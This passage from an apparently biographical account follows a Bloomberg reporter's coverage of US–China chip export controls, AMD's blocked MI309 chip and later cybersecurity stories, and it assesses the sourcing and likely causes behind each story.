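Wang told legislators that the four companies were working on waste water and environmental projects, which were not among the core technologies Taiwan keeps from China. A chip plant can't run without treating its waste water, so the work could be legal and still help Huawei.

According to the story's opening, the investigation would examine whether the companies had violated US sanctions, but the details suggest the issue was compliance with Taiwan's own rules. An unnamed ministry official told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the ministry would check whether the companies had done only the business in China that Taipei had approved. The Associated Press also treated it as a question of Taiwanese law in Newsday's *Taiwan probes firms suspected of selling chip equipment to China's Huawei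 despite* (2023). By 6 October the ministry had summoned the companies for questioning.

In November, Lee returned to chip packaging with a feature on how the step, long treated by the industry as an afterthought, was becoming a new front in the conflict between the United States and China. The feature continued the argument of her chiplet story for Reuters.

Washington was also restricting who could invest in American chip companies. Late that month Bloomberg reported that the US government had forced Prosperity7, a venture capital fund backed by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its stake in Rain AI. Rain is a Silicon Valley startup that was designing AI chips, and its investors included Sam Altman of OpenAI. The order followed a review by CFIUS, the committee that had not been told of a Chinese buyer when zGlue sold its chiplet patents. The Rain case was simpler because a foreign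 fund had bought shares in an American company, the kind of deal the committee was set up to review.

In December Lee and Ian King reported that Arm, the chip designer that SoftBank had failed to sell to Nvidia, had laid off more than 70 software engineers in China and would move some of the jobs to other countries. Fortune's headline connects the cuts to US chip restrictions. The restrictions may well have made it less attractive to keep engineers in China, but companies also move jobs to save money or reorganise, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart.

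### AMD's China chip

Nvidia had responded to each round of export controls with a weaker chip for China, beginning with the A800. In March 2024, Lee and Hawkins (2024) reported that AMD had also tried to make a weaker chip for the Chinese market and that US officials had stopped it.

AMD had not needed such a chip in 2022, when it sold few AI chips in China and said it didn't expect the first controls to affect it materially. But in December 2023 it launched the MI300 line to compete with Nvidia's processors, and trying to catch up gave it good reason to want Chinese customers.

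The chip for China, which people familiar with the matter called the MI309, was less powerful than the versions AMD sold elsewhere. AMD had designed it to meet the export rules and hoped the Commerce Department would clear it for sale. Officials replied that it was still too powerful and that AMD would need a licence.

The story does not explain which of the October 2023 limits the chip exceeded. Without the MI309's specifications, readers cannot tell whether AMD narrowly exceeded a limit or read the rules differently from the officials.

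The licence requirement may have been close to a ban in practice, because until January 2026 the Commerce Department presumed it would deny licences for such chips to China. Lee and Hawkins could not establish whether AMD was applying for one. They also didn't know which Chinese customer wanted the chips, and the customer's identity could have influenced the decision.

All the main facts came from people who asked not to be identified because the matter was private. The story does not specify how many there were or whether they were on the company's side or the government's. AMD had no immediate comment, and the Commerce Department's export bureau declined to comment. The A800 story had been much easier to check, because Chinese companies had advertised the chip online and Nvidia confirmed that it existed. Readers of the AMD story had to trust the reporters' judgement of their sources, and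 investors seem to have done so, as AMD's shares fell 3 percent before the market opened.

The immediate effect on China was probably small. Tencent and Baidu had said they had enough Nvidia chips in stock to keep improving their chatbots for another year or two, and Huawei was developing its own AI chips. AMD kept pursuing the Chinese market, as its later revenue-sharing deal with the US government shows.

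The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Since 15 January 2026, however, it has reviewed licence applications for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Chips that enter the United States for required testing on their way to China would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced* (2026). A further rule, in force by 19 November 2026 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres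 abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that it also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

### Cybersecurity and the latest known work

In December 2024, Lee worked with Ian King and Ryan Gould on a story about Intel's search for a new chief executive. The outside candidates included the head of Marvell, the chipmaker whose part she had once traced to a Russian drone. On 23 April 2025, she and King reported that Intel was about to announce plans to cut more than 20 percent of its staff, on top of about 15,000 job cuts it had announced the previous August. In May, she helped cover Computex.

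Her next known story, which the Japan Times ran on 22 July, was about Microsoft's rush to stop a hacking campaign. Unidentified attackers were exploiting a flaw in SharePoint, the company's software for managing and sharing documents, to break into the systems of governments, businesses and other organisations.

In September she reported a South Korean cybersecurity company's finding that North Korean hackers had used ChatGPT to help forge a South Korean military identity card. The hackers used the image to make a phishing message look more credible.

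In December 2025 she covered a data breach that had exposed personal details from about 34 million customer accounts at Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer.

None of Lee's listed Bloomberg stories before July 2025 was about hacking, and none of the known ones since then is about chips or Taiwan's manufacturers. She may have moved to a cybersecurity beat, though three stories in six months are not many. She may instead have been given a series of assignments about Korea, since she is a native Korean speaker and two of the three stories are about South Korean targets. The SharePoint story fits that explanation badly, although breaking news of that size can draw in reporters from other beats. A move to cybersecurity seems somewhat more likely, but only a staff page or a longer run of stories would settle the question.

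The Coupang story is her latest known byline. Searches found no bylines from 2026 and no current job title. In November 2026 the newest story on Fortune's page for her was the one about the forged identity card, but that page also omits the Coupang story, so it is poor evidence that she had stopped writing. She may still work at Bloomberg, but the latest evidence is from December 2025.
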